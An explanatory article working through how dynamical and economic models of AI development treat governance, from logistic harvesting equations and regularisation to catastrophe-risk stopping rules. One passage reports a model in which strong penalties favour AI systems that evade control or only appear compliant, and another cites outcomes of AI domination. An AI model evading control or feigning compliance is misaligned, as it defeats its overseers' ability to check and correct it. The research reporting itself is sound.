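# How mathematical models of AI development represent governance and regulation

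## What a dynamical model is, and where governance enters it

Mathematical models of AI development use a few quantities that change over time, such as the capability of AI systems, the number of developers who skip safety work, or the skill people keep when machines do more of their thinking. Governance means the laws, standards, company policies and treaties that constrain what developers build and release. It appears in these models as an extra term, limit or quantity. Much of the mathematics comes from ecology, where textbooks use it to model populations that grow while people harvest them. Most of the AI models are theoretical, many are recent preprints, and few have been fitted to data.

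A dynamical model is a set of equations that gives the rate of change of each quantity from the present values of all of them. Starting from known values, a modeller can use the equations to calculate the values a moment later, then a moment after that, and so on.

### One equation, step by step

Let A stand for the level of AI development, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a natural ceiling, set by energy, data and hardware). Suppose that development feeds on itself, because existing systems earn money and help to build the next ones. Growth is then proportional to A, at a growth rate r. Suppose also that growth slows as the ceiling comes near, in proportion to the room left, 1 − A. Together these assumptions give the logistic equation:

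dA/dt = rA(1 − A)

The left side is the rate at which A changes. With r = 0.5 per year and A = 0.1, the rate is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.045 a year. Growth is fastest at A = 0.5, where it reaches 0.125 a year, and falls to zero as A approaches 1.

Now let regulators take out a fixed fraction g of existing development each year, say by withdrawing licences:

dA/dt = rA(1 − A) − gA

A stops changing when the right side, which factors into A(r − g − rA), is zero. This happens at A = 0 and at A = 1 − g/r. If g is below r, any positive A moves toward 1 − g/r. If g is above r, 1 − g/r is negative and has no meaning as a value of A. In that case r − g − rA is negative for every positive A, so A shrinks toward zero.

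With r still at 0.5 and g = 0, A settles at its ceiling of 1. With g = 0.1, it settles at 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8, where growth and removal are both 0.08 a year. With g = 0.6, removal exceeds growth at every level of A above zero, so A falls toward zero. Setting g = 0.1 also slows growth: A takes about 6.1 years to climb from 0.1 to 0.5, compared with about 4.4 years without governance.

Ecologists use a similar model. *Constant effort harvesting model*, a teaching note on harvested populations, has the product of "catchability" and harvesting effort in place of g, and the population settles at the same fraction of its ceiling.

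### The vocabulary

A is a state variable, a quantity the model tracks. Both r and g are parameters, values the modeller fixes before the run starts, and g is the governance strength. An equilibrium is a state in which nothing changes, so a system that starts there remains there for all time (LibreTexts, *Notions of Stability*).

An equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. When g = 0.1, the equilibrium at A = 0.8 is stable. If A rises to 0.9, growth is 0.045 and removal is 0.09, so A falls back. If A drops to 0.7, growth is 0.105 and removal is 0.07, so A rises again. Zero is also an equilibrium, but it is unstable because even the smallest amount of AI development grows. A stable equilibrium is not necessarily a good one. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) models public trust in institutions alongside controversy over AI. Its results include stable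 low-trust regimes, and it treats fairness as independent of stability.

A basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the system ends in the same long-run state. Santa Fe Institute's *basin of attraction*, a glossary entry, compares it to a drainage basin, in which all surface water flows to the lowest point. The example so far has a dull basin, because with g = 0.1 every positive start leads to 0.8. A small change makes it more interesting. Let regulators remove a fixed amount c each year in place of a fixed fraction, as a compliance burden might if it were equally heavy for a small industry and a large one:

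dA/dt = rA(1 − A) − c

With c = 0.08 there are two equilibria, a stable one at 0.8 and an unstable one at 0.2. An industry that starts above 0.2 settles at 0.8, and one that starts below 0.2 shrinks to zero.

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, mapped basins in a larger model with four state variables: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. On a 35 by 35 grid of starting values for AI development and governance, 52.5% of the points ended in coexistence, 40.5% in domination by AI and 7.0% in a state of low benefit to both sides. Because the author chose the grid, these shares are not probabilities of each outcome.

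A tipping point, or bifurcation, is a parameter value at which an equilibrium disappears or stops being stable. In the version with a fixed fraction, it lies at g = r. As g rises towards 0.5, the positive equilibrium falls gradually, reaching zero exactly when zero becomes stable, so an observer would see the decline coming. This is called a transcritical bifurcation. The version with a fixed amount gives much less warning. At c = 0.12 the two equilibria are 0.6 and 0.4; at c = 0.125 they merge at 0.5, and beyond that there is no equilibrium and A collapses. XYZ Homework's *Differential Equations, Interactive Edition* describes this pattern, a saddle-node bifurcation, as characteristic of a system that fails suddenly. Its example is a fish pond that looks healthy just below the critical harvest, although one bad season could wipe out the fish. Whether the effects of too much governance appear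 gradually or suddenly can therefore depend on a choice as small as writing gA or c.

### Which strength is best

The equation gives A = 1 for no governance, 0.8 for g = 0.1 and 0 for g = 0.6. To rank one value of g above another, the modeller has to add a measure of success, because the equation doesn't contain one.

The best rate at which to harvest a population depends on the goal. Math Insight's *Harvest of natural populations* analyzes a population with a growth rate of 0.2 per time step and finds that removing 10% each step, half the growth rate, gives the largest lasting harvest. Someone who wants to get rid of rabbits would remove more, and someone who wants as many animals as possible would remove none.

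The same holds for AI. The table below gives three scores for each governance strength, calculated with r = 0.5 after A has settled. One is the revenue from a levy at rate g. The other two count the benefit of AI as A and subtract a harm proportional to A², with a mild coefficient in one and a severe coefficient in the other. All three scores are invented for illustration.

| g | Level at which A settles | Levy revenue, gA | Mild harm, A − 0.5A² | Severe harm, A − 2A² |
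|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.094 | 0.219 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A treasury would pick g = 0.25. Someone who expects mild harm would pick no governance, and someone who expects severe harm would pick 0.375 and would prefer no AI to ungoverned AI. So "excessive governance" in these models always means excessive by the model's own measure. Chakraborty's measure, for example, is a coexistence index that is high when human viability, AI development and governance are all high and conflict is under control. Holding down AI development lowers this index by definition, whatever other effects governance has.

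### Adding people

A model with two or more state variables is coupled when each one affects how the others change. Let H be the skill people have without machine help, with 1 as its full level. Suppose that practice restores H at a rate s, that the use of AI wears it down at a rate k, and that AI development cannot rise above H because developers depend on human expertise and human-made data:

dA/dt = rA(H − A) − gA

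dH/dt = s(1 − H) − kAH

With s and k both at 0.1 and r still at 0.5, A and H both settle at about 0.62 without governance. With g = 0.1, A settles at about 0.48 and H at about 0.68. Governance of this strength lowered A by 0.20 when A was modelled alone. Here it lowers A by only 0.14 because people recover some skill and that raises the ceiling on AI, the kind of effect that is easy to miss in a verbal argument.

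Published models have the same structure as this toy pair of equations. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) let machine capability grow logistically towards a ceiling that depends on two human abilities, reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge. Machine capability in turn alters the rates at which those abilities change, and this influence can be positive (helpful) or negative (harmful). When they varied one influence at a time, both abilities rose if it was helpful and fell if it was harmful. The direction of the result therefore depends on the sign they assumed, and they acknowledge that the actual sign is an open empirical question.

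Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model humans and AI systems as two coupled populations. The behaviour of AI systems affects how fast the human population grows, and human support affects how fast AI systems multiply. When AI can keep growing without human help, this coupling can amplify a trend in either direction. For example, a smaller human population can give less support, which weakens the advantage of AI systems that help humans, and the human population then shrinks further.

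### Six ways for governance to enter

The term gA is only one option. Modellers have at least six:

- A penalty grows with the thing it is meant to restrain, as gA does. Chakraborty's formal model subtracts a governance penalty from the overall score that the system climbs, a device that statisticians know as regularisation.
- A stopping date lets growth run freely until a chosen time and then sets r to zero. In the one-variable example, with a start at 0.1 and no penalty, a stop after 4.4 years freezes A at 0.5.
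- Under a hard limit A follows its ungoverned path up to some level, say 0.6, and may not pass it. This amounts to a penalty of zero below the limit and an infinite one above it.
- Governance can also change payoffs, so that some behaviour earns less and becomes rarer. Lo and Zhao find that penalties on AI systems that serve only their own replication work in a middle range: weak ones do not deter, and, because human evaluation is imperfect, very strong ones favour systems that evade control or merely look compliant.
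- A limit on reliance restrains the users and leaves the technology alone. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, track human cognition, data quality and model capability, and report a critical degree of reliance beyond which the system settles into a degraded state.
- Governance can be a state variable with its own equation, which strengthens or weakens in response to the others, often after a delay. Chakraborty's simulation treats it this way, even though the formal model in the same paper has it as a penalty.

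These can affect A differently even when they lead to the same final value. When r = 0.5, a penalty of g = 0.2 and a hard limit at 0.6 both leave A at 0.6, but the penalty slows growth from the start, while the limit has no effect until A reaches 0.6. If r then doubles, A rises to 0.8 under the penalty and stays at 0.6 under the limit.

### What such models are for

Most of these models do not make forecasts. Wu and colleagues write that precise quantitative modelling is not their aim, and Chakraborty does not try to estimate real-world parameters. Jolakoski and colleagues do tie machine capability to published test scores, which put it at roughly 54% of their human reference value, but they describe this as a calibration, not a validated comparison of human and machine intelligence.

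*Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) lists sixteen reasons to build a model other than prediction. Epstein points out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes without predicting when the next one will happen. He also argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already using a model, but an unwritten one whose assumptions nobody can inspect. A written model lets other people change an assumption and see what follows, and test many parameter values to find which uncertainties matter and where the thresholds are.

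In the one-variable example, the level at which A settles depends only on the ratio g/r. With a governance strength of 0.3, A settles at 0.7 if r is 1 and at 0.4 if r is 0.5, and AI development falls to zero if r is 0.25. Knowing exactly how strict the rules are therefore reveals very little about the outcome unless one also knows how fast the technology would grow without them.

Models can also test whether an argument's conclusion follows from its assumptions. Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues (2014) call these proof-of-concept models in *Not Just a Theory* and give an example from evolutionary biology. Biologists had long assumed that animals that stay near their birthplace would evolve altruism more easily because their neighbours are relatives. A simple model showed that competition among those relatives exactly cancels this advantage, so the argument needed further assumptions that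 nobody had stated.

In the one-variable example, even weak rules hold AI development below the level it would otherwise reach, but only because the model has a ceiling. Without the factor 1 − A, the equation becomes dA/dt = (r − g)A. With r = 0.5 and g = 0.1, A then grows without limit, and the rules only lengthen its doubling time from about 1.4 years to about 1.7. Servedio and colleagues would call the ceiling a critical assumption for the claim about weak rules, one that needs evidence before the result has any bearing on the world.

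## Governance as a penalty term

A modeller can also derive the term gA in the one-variable example by defining a score for the whole system, subtracting a penalty of ½gA² from it, and letting A move towards higher scores. The slope of ½gA² is gA, so the penalty becomes a removal rate in the equation of motion. Chakraborty's formal model of April 2026 treats governance this way, as a form of regularisation.

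### Regularisation in statistics

Suppose an analyst predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms. Each predictor gets a coefficient, the weight it carries in the prediction, and the standard method, least squares, picks the coefficients that make the total squared error as small as possible. Big houses have many rooms, so the two predictors rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.99, the coefficients c₁ and c₂ might have to solve these equations (after suitable scaling):

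c₁ + 0.99c₂ = 1.00

0.99c₁ + c₂ = 0.98

The solution is c₁ = 1.50 and c₂ = −0.50, which would mean that extra rooms make a house cheaper. If a second sample of houses gives 0.98 and 1.00 on the right-hand side, a change of about 2%, the coefficients become −0.50 and 1.50. The data determine the sum of the two coefficients quite well but hardly constrain the difference.

Ridge regression deals with this by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, to the quantity the analyst minimises. In the equations, the penalty adds λ to the two diagonal entries, the ones that were equal to 1. With λ = 0.1:

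1.1c₁ + 0.99c₂ = 1.00

0.99c₁ + 1.1c₂ = 0.98

The coefficients are now 0.56 and 0.38, and the second sample gives 0.38 and 0.56. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) gives the general formula, (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the predictors, y holds the prices, and λI adds λ to each diagonal entry of XᵀX. It shrinks some combinations of coefficients much more than others. A combination with strength d² in the data keeps a share d²/(d² + λ) of its unpenalised value. Here the sum of the coefficients has strength 1.99 and keeps 95%, while their difference has strength 0.01 and keeps 9%.

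The penalty makes the estimate steadier but also pulls it away from its unpenalised value. The systematic part of the resulting error is called bias, and the part due to random variation in the sample is called variance. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives formulas for both. For a single predictor with a strength of 1, a true coefficient of 2 and a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error, which is squared bias plus variance, is (4λ² + 1)/(1 + λ)². This equals 1 without a penalty, 0.8 at λ = 0.25 and 1.25 at λ = 1, and it approaches 4 as λ grows and the estimate shrinks towards zero. The error is lowest at the λ where a small increase would add as much squared bias as it removes variance.

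*High heritability does not imply accurate prediction under the small additive effects* (2020) restates a theorem that Hoerl and Kennard proved in 1970, that in this setting some λ above zero always gives a lower expected squared error than no penalty. The theorem does not show that some regulation always beats none, because it relies on noise in the data and on a measure of success (distance from the true coefficients) that is separate from the penalised quantity. An analyst can also test different values of λ on data held back from the fitting, but there is no equivalent set of societies on which to test g.

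### A score for coexistence

Chakraborty's formal model has far more variables than the four in his simulation. Every person and AI system has three: physical viability, psychological trust and social legitimacy. Each AI system also has a fourth, developmental freedom, which represents its own bounded growth. A society of 100 people and 10 AI systems would have 340 variables. The symbol x stands for the whole list.

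In the model, a compatibility score helps determine how strongly a person and an AI system affect each other. Each side needs certain things and supplies others, such as information, energy, maintenance and data. The score is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1: how closely the AI system's supplies match the person's needs, and how closely the person's supplies match the system's needs. The strength of their link is this score multiplied by the intensity of their contact.

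The system as a whole climbs the score J:

J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC

The Greek letters are weights (this λ has nothing to do with the λ of ridge regression), and the five terms work as follows.

- S, safety, is minus half the square of each viability, trust and legitimacy value, with a further cost for differences between neighbours in the network. The name is a little misleading, since S is highest when viability, trust and legitimacy are all zero. What it does mathematically is keep them from growing too large.
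- U, mutual utility, adds the strength of each link times the levels at its two ends. It also adds outside support, b, for each variable.
- R, reversibility, equals −½xᵀGx, where G is a governance matrix that penalises irreversible escalation. If G has entries only on its diagonal, R is the ridge penalty with a separate strength for each variable.
- D, developmental freedom, rewards growth in AI systems while they are small. Squared and fourth-power penalties outweigh the reward when they are large.
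- C, conflict, has the same squared form as R and penalises antagonism between agents.

Each variable moves in the direction that raises J, at a speed equal to the slope of J in that direction. This gives the equation of motion:

dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³

The cubic term is the slope of the fourth-power penalty, and it acts as a brake that is negligible for small values and very strong for large ones. A is no longer the level of AI development here. It is a matrix, a table of numbers recording how each variable affects the rate of change of every other:

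A = Q + γG + λK − δM

Q represents self-regulation (each variable's tendency to fall back by itself), G governance, K the conflict penalties and M mutual reinforcement. Q, G and K counteract growth, while M has a minus sign because it promotes growth.

The model is specified loosely in places. Mutual utility has weight β in J, but M enters the matrix with δ, the weight on developmental freedom. Governance also appears twice, once in G and once in a smaller matrix inside Q that acts only on developmental freedom. Neither slip affects the theorems, which depend only on the final matrix.

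The missing links between layers are a bigger problem. Q and M connect physical variables only to other physical variables, trust only to trust, and the developmental freedom of AI systems only to that of other AI systems. Restraining AI development therefore has no effect on people unless a modeller adds a link in G or K. Chakraborty argues that the physical, psychological and social worlds evolve together, but his equations leave this coupling to these two matrices, whose entries he does not specify.

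### The stability condition

Without the cubic damping term, the system is at rest when x = A⁻¹b, which is the ridge formula with γG in place of λI. In regression, the resistance from the data in some direction can be close to zero, which makes the estimate erratic, but it cannot be negative. In Chakraborty's matrix, this resistance can be negative because M enters with a minus sign, and the variables then grow without bound.

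He proves that if A is positive definite, J has a single peak and the system reaches it from every starting point. Positive definite means that every combination of variables, pushed away from zero, meets net resistance. Checking every combination is laborious in a large system, so he also gives a simpler condition that is enough to guarantee it:

λ_min(Q + γG + λK) > δλ_max(M)

Here λ_min is the weakest resistance in any direction (the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix) and λ_max is the strongest reinforcement in any direction (the largest eigenvalue). To meet the condition, self-regulation, governance and conflict penalties must together outweigh mutual reinforcement, even when resistance is weakest and reinforcement is strongest. More governance therefore makes the condition easier to meet. Surprisingly, larger entries in the conflict matrix do too, because antagonism weakens both sides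 and so counts as resistance.

### People and AI, with one variable each

The smallest useful case has one layer, with x₁ as the level of people and x₂ as the level of AI. Self-regulation is 1 for people and 1 + g for AI, so governance restrains only AI. Each side gains m for every unit of the other, each receives outside support of 1, and there is no cubic brake:

dx₁/dt = 1 − x₁ + mx₂

dx₂/dt = 1 − (1 + g)x₂ + mx₁

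The variable for people, x₁, stops changing when x₁ = 1 + mx₂. Substituting this into the second equation gives a right-hand side of (1 + m) − (1 + g − m²)x₂. Each unit of AI, x₂, lowers this expression by 1 + g through its own restraints and raises it by m² through people, because it increases x₁ by m and each unit of x₁ adds m to the expression. The system settles only if the reduction is larger than the increase, so g must exceed m² − 1. With m = 1.2, g must exceed 0.44.

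*Growth modeling approach with the Verhulst coexistence dynamic properties for regulation purposes* gives a rule for any two populations that help each other. They reach finite levels only if the product of their couplings is below 1. Here the couplings are m and m/(1 + g), which gives the same threshold.

Above the threshold, people settle at (1 + g + m)/(1 + g − m²) and AI at (1 + m)/(1 + g − m²). The table gives the results for m = 1.2 and for a stronger coupling, m = 1.5.

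| g | People, m = 1.2 | AI, m = 1.2 | People, m = 1.5 | AI, m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 0.5 | 45 | 36.7 | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | 5.71 | 3.93 | no limit | no limit |
| 1.5 | 3.49 | 2.08 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.69 | 1.41 | 6 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 0.62 | 2.36 | 0.91 |
| Without bound | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When g is below the threshold, governance slows growth but doesn't stop it. With m = 1.2, both levels eventually double about every 3.5 units of time at g = 0 and about every 12 units at g = 0.3. Above the threshold, the system is stable, and the levels at which it settles fall as g increases. The level for people would be 1 without AI, so they gain 4.71 from AI at g = 1 and 0.74 at g = 4. Raising g from 1 to 4 therefore removes 84% of the benefit.

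Unlike in the one-variable example, AI stays above zero here no matter how large g is, because outside support keeps adding to it even when very little is left.

The shape of the penalty also matters, because a fixed charge that eliminates a small AI sector can fail to contain a large one. Hastie contrasts ridge with the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of coefficients instead of their squares and can therefore set some of them to exactly zero. The lasso's counterpart here is a fixed charge, like c in the one-variable example, which replaces gx₂ as long as there is any AI. With m = 1.2 and people at 1, the push behind a very small AI sector is 2.2, so a charge of 3 eliminates it. But the feedback through people grows with AI, while the charge stays the same. The two balance when AI is at about 1.82 and people are at 3.18, and from anywhere above both levels the system grows without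 limit.

### How much is too much

In regression, the best penalty lies somewhere between zero and infinity, but J can't be used to find a best strength of governance. The penalty is part of J, so a larger G lowers J or leaves it unchanged at every state, and its maximum can't rise. In the two-variable case, J at rest equals half the sum of the two levels: 4.82 at g = 1, 1.18 at g = 4, and 0.5 as g goes to infinity. Among values of g high enough for the system to settle, J is highest just above the threshold, where both levels are enormous.

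Below the threshold, J rises forever. The runaway that governance prevents in this model is one in which people and AI both flourish without end, and J ranks it above every stable outcome. (In Chakraborty's simulation, by contrast, too little and too much governance both lower the coexistence index, which is a different measure.)

Ecologists encountered this decades ago. *Ecological theory of mutualism* (Hale and Valdovinos, 2021) reviews models of two species that benefit each other, beginning with one that Gause and Witt proposed in the 1930s. If each species can survive alone and benefits rise in proportion to the partner's numbers, the two coexist stably when coupling is weak and grow without limit when it is strong. The theoretical ecologist Robert May called unlimited growth a "silly solution", but Vandermeer and Boucher defended it as a sign that both species would persist. Later modellers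 mostly let the benefits level off because pollinators, for example, can visit only so many flowers in a day.

The case for a penalty therefore has to come from outside J. One reason to avoid unlimited growth is that no real system can sustain it, so something the equations omit would end it, perhaps unpleasantly. If a regulator accepts this, uncertainty about the coupling is a reason for a margin of safety. With m = 1.2, g = 1 is comfortably above the threshold. If m turns out to be 1.5, the threshold is 1.25 and g = 1 is too weak. Setting g = 2 is safe in both cases, but if m is actually 1.2, people end up at 2.69 instead of 5.71. A value only just above the higher threshold would be a poor choice because the levels there are very sensitive to small errors in m. At g = 1.5, for instance, raising m from 1.5 to 1.55 takes people from 16 to about 42.

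Chakraborty shows that strengthening a reciprocal link never lowers any variable's resting value, provided that the cubic brake is negligible, outside support is not negative, and no pair of variables does each other net harm. He takes this as formal support for reciprocity. In the two-variable case with g = 1, raising m from 1.2 to 1.3 increases the resting value of the people variable from 5.71 to 10.6, but it also brings the system closer to m = 1.41, where it stops being stable. Both effects occur because each side returns more of what it receives.

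Stability also depends on the number of links. Suppose a link of strength 0.1 connects every person to every AI system, with self-regulation as before. With 10 people and 10 systems, any positive g is enough for stability. With 20 of each, g must exceed 3, and with 100 of each it must exceed 99. These figures assume that contact with one more system doesn't reduce contact with the others. If each person instead divides a fixed amount of attention among the systems, and the numbers of people and systems stay equal, the required g doesn't rise. Chakraborty limits the intensity of each contact to between 0 and 1 but doesn't limit the total.

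### The cubic brake

Chakraborty's existence theorem states that J always has a maximum, so the system always has at least one equilibrium. His proof relies on the fourth-power penalty to make J fall in every direction once the variables are large, which works only if every variable has such a penalty. But he defines this penalty for the developmental freedom of AI systems and sets ν to zero for any variable without one. By his definitions, those variables include viability, trust and legitimacy.

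The two-variable case is a counterexample. With m = 1.2 and g = 0.44, people are at rest when x₁ = 1 + 1.2x₂, and AI is at rest when 1.44x₂ = 1 + 1.2x₁. Substituting the first equation into the second gives 1.44x₂ = 2.2 + 1.44x₂, which has no solution, so there is no equilibrium. The theorem can be repaired by assuming either that every variable has a brake or that A is positive definite, since J has a peak in both cases. His convergence theorem already assumes that A is positive definite, so it is unaffected.

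A self-limiting brake on AI can prevent a runaway even without governance. If a weak brake, 0.1x₂³, applies to AI alone and m stays at 1.2, the system without governance settles at 4.98 for people and 3.32 for AI from every starting point. With g = 1, the levels fall to 3.58 and 2.15, so governance makes both sides smaller but isn't needed to prevent a runaway. The claim that governance stabilises coexistence therefore depends on how strongly AI development would limit itself, which is an empirical question that the model leaves open.

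*Will a large complex model ecosystem be viable?* instead multiplies each species' growth by a factor that falls to zero at a maximum abundance. Both this factor and the cubic term prevent unlimited growth, but only the cubic term shifts equilibria that lie below the maximum.

### What the corollary guarantees

Chakraborty's corollary about governance concludes that the left side of the stability condition rises when G increases, but Chakraborty shows only that it cannot fall. If governance acts on AI alone, the left side may not change. In the two-variable case, the resistances are 1 for people and 1 + g for AI. The left side is the smaller of the two, which is 1 whatever g is, and it would have to exceed the reinforcement of 1.2. The condition is therefore never met, although the system is stable whenever g exceeds 0.44.

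This is a fault of the shortcut, which compares the weakest resistance with the strongest reinforcement even when they lie in different directions. The exact measure is the smallest eigenvalue of A as a whole, which also gives how fast the slowest disturbance dies away. It is −0.2 at g = 0, zero at g = 0.44, 0.2 at g = 1 and 0.67 at g = 4. The eigenvalue rises by less and less as g grows and never reaches 1, because restraining AI does not make people's own level recover faster. A penalty of strength g on both variables would raise it by g and stabilise the system at g = 0.2.

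Positive definiteness also implies a single equilibrium with one basin of attraction, so a society's starting point cannot lock it into domination by AI. Chakraborty's simulation has several basins, so its equations must lie outside the case his stability theorem covers. He acknowledges that the theorems do not map out the unstable regime.

### Outcomes the form excludes

The model's structure rules out two other outcomes, whatever numbers go into it. One is a cycle. Each variable changes in the direction that raises J, so J increases until everything stops, and the system can never return to a state it has left. *FlowClass.jl* (2025), which describes software for classifying dynamical systems, lists the absence of repeating orbits as a standard property of such gradient systems.

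Treating governance as a penalty term assumes that all the variables climb the same score, but companies, users and governments usually have different aims. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) studies learners that each follow the slope of their own objective. Except in a special class called potential games, their joint movement doesn't climb any single score and can settle into a repeating cycle. Researchers have seen such oscillations in generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) analyses Hamiltonian games, an opposite extreme to potential games. The players' movement in these games conserves a quantity, as a frictionless pendulum conserves energy, and can circle indefinitely.

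The other excluded outcome is one-sided exploitation. A system can climb a single score only if the effect of x₁ on the growth of x₂ equals the effect of x₂ on the growth of x₁. Chakraborty gets this equality by averaging how well each side meets the other's needs. If an AI system supplies exactly what a person needs and the person supplies nothing the system needs, the two matches are 1 and 0, the compatibility score is 0.5, and both sides benefit equally. Unequal benefits would change little in a two-variable model, because a change of units can make them equal. But if a link helps one side and harms the other, no change of units can give both effects the same sign.

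Reversing one sign in the worked example shows how much this leaves out. If AI still gains 1.2 from each unit of people, but people lose 1.2 for each unit of AI, the system is stable for every g, including zero. It also recovers from disturbances faster than the mutually beneficial version does at any strength of governance. With g = 0, AI settles at 0.90 and people at −0.08, far below the level of 1 they would have without AI.

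Larger systems often show the same pattern. In *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2011), Allesina and Tang extended May's work on randomly assembled ecosystems to particular kinds of relationship. They found that predator–prey links make stability more likely and mutually beneficial links make it less likely. With one choice of parameters, a random ecosystem violates their stability criterion at 40 species, while a predator–prey ecosystem doesn't violate it until 304. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) attributes the difference to the direction in which the links push the eigenvalues. Predator–prey links mainly add oscillation, which self-regulation can damp, while mutually beneficial links mainly add growth. However, *Reconciling cooperation, biodiversity and stability in complex ecological communities* (2018) presents a model in which cooperation makes communities more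 stable as they get larger.

The exploitative version, by contrast, is stable without governance, but raising g from 0 to 1 increases the value for people from −0.08 to 0.23, and raising g to 4 increases it to 0.59. In the mutually beneficial version, raising g from 1 to 4 lowered the value for people from 5.71 to 1.74. Whether a stricter penalty on AI helps or hurts people in this model depends on the sign of AI's effect on them, and Chakraborty's reinforcement matrix allows only a positive effect.

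## Governance as a choice of when to slow or stop

Chakraborty's score J ranks endless growth above every stable outcome, so it gives no reason to restrain AI. Several economists supply a reason by adding a chance of catastrophe to their models. In these models, an imagined planner who acts for everyone weighs the income AI brings against the chance of losing everything. Governance means choosing how long AI runs or how fast the economy adopts it.

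### The stopping rule

The simplest of these models is in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023 working paper; published in a journal in 2024). While AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, so after T years it has risen from c₀ to c = c₀exp(gT). Running AI also carries a yearly risk δ of human extinction, so humanity survives with probability exp(−δT). Once AI stops, the risk ends and consumption stays at c forever. Jones simplifies further by letting all the growth and risk arrive at once.

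Let u(c) be the utility a person gets from a year at consumption c, with death counting as zero. The planner picks T to maximize exp(−δT)u(c). Population size and the discounting of future years multiply this by a constant, so they don't affect the choice of T.

Running AI slightly longer has a cost of δu(c), the risk times what people would lose. It has a benefit of gcu′(c), where u′(c) is the wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. The planner stops when the two are equal:

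u(c) / (cu′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. This value rises as people get richer, since extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose.

Jones assumes growth of 10% a year, five times the American average, and a risk of 1% a year, which he admits is made up. The right side is then 10, so the planner runs AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10.

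How long that takes depends on the shape of u. With today's consumption set to 1, logarithmic utility is u(c) = 6 + ln c, which is also the value of a year of life. This value reaches 10 when ln c = 4, a 55-fold rise in consumption. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of catastrophe over that time is 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%.

Risk aversion measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises, and it equals 1 for logarithmic utility. If risk aversion is 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. This value reaches 10 at c = 1.57, after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of catastrophe. Both results match the figures in the paper.

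The answer varies so much because the second function, with risk aversion of 2, caps wellbeing at 7. Wellbeing is 6 today, so even infinite consumption would add only 1, while extinction would destroy 6. Logarithmic utility has no such cap, and the 55-fold rise in consumption takes wellbeing from 6 to 10. Allowing for the chance of extinction, stopping AI at the best time gives expected wellbeing of 6.70 under logarithmic utility and 6.08 with risk aversion of 2, compared with 6 for never starting. With risk aversion of 2, running AI for about ten years is no better than never starting, and running it for 40 years gives 4.68. If nobody ever stops it, extinction is eventually certain under either function.

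The table applies the same rule to other yearly risks. Jones gives the rows for 1% and 2%.

| Yearly risk | Years of AI, logarithmic | Total risk | Years of AI, risk aversion 2 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a yearly risk of 2%, the ratio g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner stops immediately whatever the utility function. Halving the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% raises the total risk the planner accepts, because a safer AI is worth running for longer. With logarithmic utility and a 0.5% risk, the planner runs the AI until people consume 1.2 million times as much as today, which is a good reason to distrust an unbounded utility function.

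Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the moment of adoption. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, the largest risk worth taking is about 35% when utility is nearly logarithmic and 4.9% when risk aversion is 2. Making consumption infinite overnight raises the 4.9% only to 7.1%. But if AI with 10% growth also halves the death rate, it rises to 29%, because longer lives and extinction are both measured in years of life, and the ceiling on wellbeing doesn't limit the benefit of extra years.

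### Learning before adoption

Jones's planner knows the risk from the start and learns nothing more about it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a planner who learns over time whether AI is harmful. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster occurs, the new technology starts to damage every sector using it, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

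The planner initially assigns a probability μ of 20% to a disaster coming. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, so each year without a disaster lowers μ slightly. It falls to 8.4% after 20 such years and to 3.3% after 40.

Take a sector in which the old technology produces 1 and the new one q, and in which a disaster would do damage of D times q a year. When the damage is at least as large as the new technology's output, the sector should switch once

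q − 1 > μλη[1/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)q/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μλ is the yearly chance of a disaster, with λ = 0.05, and η = 0.5 is the chance that the sector is stuck with the new technology afterwards. The bracket is the present value of what a stuck sector loses, which is the output of the old technology plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output. The discount rate ρ is 4%, and the old technology improves at g_O = 2% a year.

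If the new technology improves at g_N = 2.6% a year, a sector with D = 3 should wait about 35 years before adopting it. If it improves at 3.8%, the wait is about 48 years. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption across all sectors, with damages from one to five times output, takes about 40 years at the lower rate and almost 60 at the higher rate.

In this model, a better technology justifies a longer wait before adoption because the damage grows with the technology's power. At 2.6% growth, a permanent stream of damage has a present value of 71 times the first year's damage. At 3.8%, the multiple is 500 because growth almost cancels the discounting. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

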